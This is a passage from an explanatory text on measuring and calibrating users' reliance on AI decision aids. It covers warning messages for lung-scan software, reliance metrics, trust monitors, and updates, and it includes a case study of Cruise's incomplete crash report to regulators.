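With the new message, users reject 20 more answers than before. Of those, 4 are wrong and 16 are right, so the message prevents 4 errors and causes 16. The system's answers are right 80% of the time in general, so users would have done as well by rejecting 20 more answers at random. They trust the system less, but they are no better at knowing when to trust it. Their acceptance rate has also moved further from the system's 80% accuracy, falling from 84% to 64%.

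Some common measures would not detect this. One of the three definitions of excessive reliance that Figliè and colleagues list is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. By that definition, users relied too much with the old message (84% acceptance against 80% accuracy) but don't with the new one. For cases where the person first disagreed with the advice, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of relying on right advice by the rate of relying on wrong advice. A similar ratio here rises from 1.5 to 1.75, which looks like an improvement. It's safer to count the final decisions.

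The number of correct decisions depends on what users do after rejecting an answer. If they order a second test that is right 95% of the time, the old message leads to about 87 correct decisions and the new one to about 90, although users order 36 second tests with the new message instead of 16. The new message leads to more correct decisions whenever the second test is more than 80% accurate.

The harm from each kind of error matters too. With yes-or-no answers, the new message is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This may not be true of cancer, because a radiologist who dismisses a real nodule that the software marked has also missed a cancer.

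A better message would help users reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones. If it lowered the acceptance of wrong answers to 40% and left the acceptance of right ones at 90%, users would make 84 correct decisions. "Check every result carefully" is unlikely to do this because it applies equally to every answer, but a warning about older scanners has a better chance.

### What trust questionnaires miss

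Trust ratings and behaviour can move separately, so lower trust on a questionnaire after the new message might have falsely reassured a hospital worried about over-reliance. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people with highlights switched to right advice more often than people without them, but average trust was similar in the two groups (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale).

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI with what they did. Those who reported more reliance followed its advice more often, but their reports explained only 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less reliance. A company that tried to raise its users' reported reliance might therefore discourage those who check most carefully.

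Adding more questions may not help, because people barely distinguish between the ideas they are meant to measure. For example, in the experiment on introductions to a skin-cancer tool, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were closely correlated.

It is also hard to say which trust score is right. Beltrão and colleagues set cut-offs for their questionnaire by showing 711 people short videos about police use of face recognition and 227 people short videos about its use for payments. Participants also chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". In the payments study, the scores of people who chose neighbouring descriptions often did not differ significantly, so the researchers merged the seven into four. They did not measure how reliable either system was, so the cut-offs can help translate a score into words but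 can't show whether that much trust is deserved.

A tool can be easier to use without making people's decisions more accurate. Figliè and colleagues' participants found the chatbot less mentally demanding than the dashboard overall, but neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why people behave as they do. If radiologists ignore the software, their answers may show that they find it slow, which a new safety message would not fix.

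### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

Behavioural scores can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 38% of cases with explanations and 40% without, and the paper found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, people can raise such a score by accepting more advice, whether right or wrong.

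Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to separate following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. They define a person's reliance level using only the cases where the person and the AI disagree:

reliance level = Pr(person chooses the AI's answer | the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

They then compare the person with an ideal user, who sees the same information and always knows which of the two answers is more likely to be right.

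Suppose a radiologist and the lung software each judge whether 100 difficult scans show a nodule. They agree on 60 scans and are right about 56 of them. They disagree on the other 40. Half of these come from newer scanners, and there the software is right 18 times and the radiologist twice. The other half come from older scanners, and there the software is right 6 times and the radiologist 14. (These numbers are also invented.)

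Always following the software gives 56 + 18 + 6 = 80 correct answers, and always following the radiologist gives 56 + 2 + 14 = 72. The higher score is the baseline, *R*₀ = 80. An ideal user who knows only the type of scanner would follow the software on newer scanners and the radiologist on older ones, which gives the benchmark, *R* = 56 + 18 + 14 = 88. Combining the two can therefore add at most 88 − 80 = 8 correct answers.

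Let *B* be the number that a real user gets right, and *R*ₘ the best score possible for someone who follows the software exactly as often as that user does. Then

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

| When the two disagree, the radiologist | Correct answers (*B*) | *R*ₘ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always follows the software | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
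| follows it in half the cases, chosen at random | 76 | 88 | 0 | 1.5 |

The ideal user also follows the software in half of the disagreements, so the radiologist who chooses at random relies on it exactly the right amount. That radiologist still does worse than one who always follows it. A general warning to be careful could lead a radiologist who always follows the software to choose at random instead, which would lower the score from 80 to 76. A warning that names the older scanners could raise either radiologist's score to 88.

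Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. One came from *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, which suggested that explanations may have failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. People did accept the AI's advice more often than the ideal user would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Accepting advice in the wrong cases lowered it far more.

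In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better at this than people that even an ideal user's judgement would have added almost nothing, so no explanation could have made the combination much better than the AI alone. A hospital can avoid running a test like this by first calculating the baseline and the benchmark to see whether there is anything to gain.

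The benchmark can be too demanding. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues fitted the ideal user to the experiment's own data, so the benchmark used information about individual cases that nobody could have known in advance. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate. The method also needs people's own answers, so a hospital can't apply it to ordinary records that contain only final decisions.

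### Labels that depend on a threshold

A hospital might prefer software that continuously monitors users and warns those who trust a system too much. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a testbed for such software. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, and the testbed logged 144 steps. At each step it compared two scores between 0 and 1. One estimated the person's trust from their ratings and from whether they accepted the chatbot's answers. The other estimated the chatbot's trustworthiness, mostly from a hidden observer's judgements. The testbed labelled the person as over-trusting if the trust score was higher than the trustworthiness score by more than a set threshold, and as under-trusting if it was lower by more than that threshold.

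The testbed classified all 15 sessions as under-trust, meaning that participants trusted the chatbot too little, before anyone had used it. This resulted from how the researchers set the starting scores. The chatbot started at 0.925, its underlying model's score on a general knowledge test called MMLU, while participants' starting scores came from a questionnaire and ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. Yet participants had reported a fairly positive intention to trust the chatbot, averaging 5.0 out of 7.

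Later labels depended heavily on the threshold. With the researchers' thresholds of 0.06 to 0.08, 72% of steps counted as over-trust or under-trust. For the same behaviour, that share would have been 49% with a threshold of 0.15 and 9% with 0.30. The researchers chose the strictest threshold for the legal tasks, where they considered the risk highest, but those tasks had the lowest share of steps with either label.

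The gap between the user's trust score and the chatbot's trustworthiness score could also narrow without any improvement in the user's judgement. In all six cases where the chatbot corrected a mistake while the user trusted it too much, its trustworthiness score rose and the gap narrowed. In three of those cases, the user's trust also rose.

The testbed's standard warning for over-trust was "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." When people saw it without any other intervention, their trust scores did not change on 21 of 26 steps. This is only weak evidence that such warnings fail, because the study had so few people and no random assignment.

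Ding and colleagues built the testbed to find such problems, and they recommend starting from evidence about the task at hand or giving no label until there is enough. A hospital that buys such a monitor should ask where both scores come from. Labels based on cases with known answers, such as scans where a later biopsy established the diagnosis, would be much easier to defend.

### After an error

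A message that passes its test can still go out of date, and a visible error may change users' trust before anyone has revised the message. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study how such errors affect trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. For each question, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and learned the result. For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide throughout. For another, the AI made five confident errors in a row after the tenth question, and then its confidence became a good guide again.

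After the errors, that group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the group that never saw them. The group that saw the errors also judged the AI's answers correctly less often, 78% of the time compared with 89%. A third group saw five right answers with low confidence instead, and their bets fell less.

People stayed cautious after seeing confident errors. In a second experiment, those who saw five such errors bet an average of 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it, while those who saw none bet 6.6 and then 6.8 cents. When the confident errors affected only mathematics or only trivia questions, people lowered their bets on both kinds, though by more on the kind with the errors.

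Dhuliawala and colleagues treat this as damage because participants earned less after the AI had gone back to normal. But nobody had told participants about the change. A person who sees five confident errors in a row has good reason to be careful, and forgetting them quickly would be dangerous if the fault were still there. The game also lasted only about seven minutes and used made-up questions, so it can't show how trust recovers over months of work.

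Users must notice an error before it can affect their trust. Players in the betting game were shown every result, whereas participants in Ding and colleagues' study usually had to spot faults themselves. Trust scores in that study did not change after 16 of the 25 drops in the chatbot's performance. Staff who keep using a faulty system may not know about the fault, so a hospital can't assume they have accepted the risk.

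A message after an error should therefore say which cases it affected, whether the fault is still there, and what evidence there is of a repair. For example, it could read, "On 3 March the software missed nodules on 14 scans from Scanner 3 because of a wrong image setting. We corrected the setting on 5 March and repeated the test on 200 scans. The error did not affect scans from other machines." Staff then have a reason to recheck the Scanner 3 scans from those days, and less reason to distrust the software on the other scanners.

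### After an update

An update that makes a system more accurate can still lead its users to make worse decisions. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps following its predictions for them.

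A game tested the idea by having online workers and an AI called Marvin sort objects into defective and sound. Workers could accept Marvin's answer or give up any reward in exchange for an answer that was certain to be right. Accepting a right answer from Marvin earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and workers could learn where it failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%.

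Workers' scores improved when the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed only on small blue squares. But compared with workers whose Marvin had never been updated, scores were lower among those whose update introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. These workers had to relearn where it failed, and each mistake carried a large penalty.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

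compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Models that predicted reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital scored between 0.40 and 0.76 when retrained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, although every model improved overall. Most real updates change a model less than this retraining did.

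Developers can train an updated model to avoid new errors, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat if they want very few. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the update to each user. That might suit a private assistant, but if a hospital's radiologists all had slightly different software, the hospital could no longer send them the same warning.

If a developer can't avoid new errors, it can at least tell users where they occur. Suppose an update cuts the lung software's misses from 48 to 38 in 400. "Now 20% fewer misses" would be true, but it would hide a rise in misses on newer scanners. Radiologists who had learned to rely on the software for those scanners would now rely on it too much, and the old warning about Scanner 3 would be out of date. A better message would be: "The new version misses fewer nodules on older scanners (16 in 200, down from 36) but more on newer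 ones (22 in 200, up from 12). Search the unmarked areas on every scan."

### The Cruise crash report

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, was harmed by giving an incomplete account of a failure. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The driverless car's detection system did not register that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

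The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it without mentioning that the car had dragged a pedestrian. They tried to play a video of the crash, but the part showing the dragging failed to play. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report it filed that afternoon. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but never corrected the report, and it omitted the dragging again from another report ten days after the crash.

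Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty under NHTSA's consent order and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. It also accepted a three-year agreement with prosecutors that required a safety compliance programme and annual reports. When it reviewed its earlier crash reports, it found four that needed more detail about what the driving system had done.

Beyond the fines, Cruise faced the suspension of its California licence and a recall of its driving system, both of which Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* attributes to the crash. Chapman (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* that Cruise also stopped its driverless rides. The crash might have had these consequences even if Cruise had described it fully, so only the penalties and the agreement clearly resulted from the omission.

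Cruise's report left out the dragging, which mattered most for judging whether the car was safe. Other drivers will sometimes knock people into a robotaxi's path, and a reader who knew only about the first impact could reasonably have blamed the human driver. But the dragging revealed a separate fault in the Cruise car that could harm someone again. Handing over the video did not make up for the omission, because a written account should not depend on the reader finding the worst fact elsewhere. One sentence would have been enough: "After stopping, our car did not detect the pedestrian underneath it and dragged her more than 20 feet while pulling over."

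### When to send a new message

An organisation should decide in advance which events require a new message. Otherwise the people who have to admit a problem will also decide whether it is serious enough to mention.

| Trigger | Example | What to tell users |
|---|---|---|
| An update moves the errors | The lung software now misses more nodules on newer scanners. | Where it has become better and worse |
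| A new kind of failure | A robotaxi does not detect a person underneath it. | What happened, and what to do until there is a repair |
| More failures than the message allows for | The message says "up to 3 in 1,000", and the next 1,000 uses bring 8 failures. | The new rate, and whether anyone knows the cause |
| An assumption stops being true | The bank opens accounts for children, whom the proof about its investment adviser does not cover. | Who or what the old result no longer covers |
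| Users act differently from the people in the test | Radiologists have stopped searching unmarked areas. | The instruction again, in different words or built into the software |

If the true rate were 3 failures in 1,000 uses, chance could explain a few extra failures, but it would produce 8 or more only about 1% of the time. The organisation should therefore not wait for another 1,000 uses.

After a serious injury, the first message should go out before anyone knows the cause. It can say what happened, what is still unknown, what users should do meanwhile and when they will hear more. For less urgent changes, the organisation has time to repeat the comprehension test and the decision task. Small changes that would not affect anyone's decision can go in the version history.

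The organisation also has to remove the old message wherever it appears. A radiologist who finds last year's warning about Scanner 3 taped to a monitor can't tell that it no longer applies unless the warning has a date and version number.
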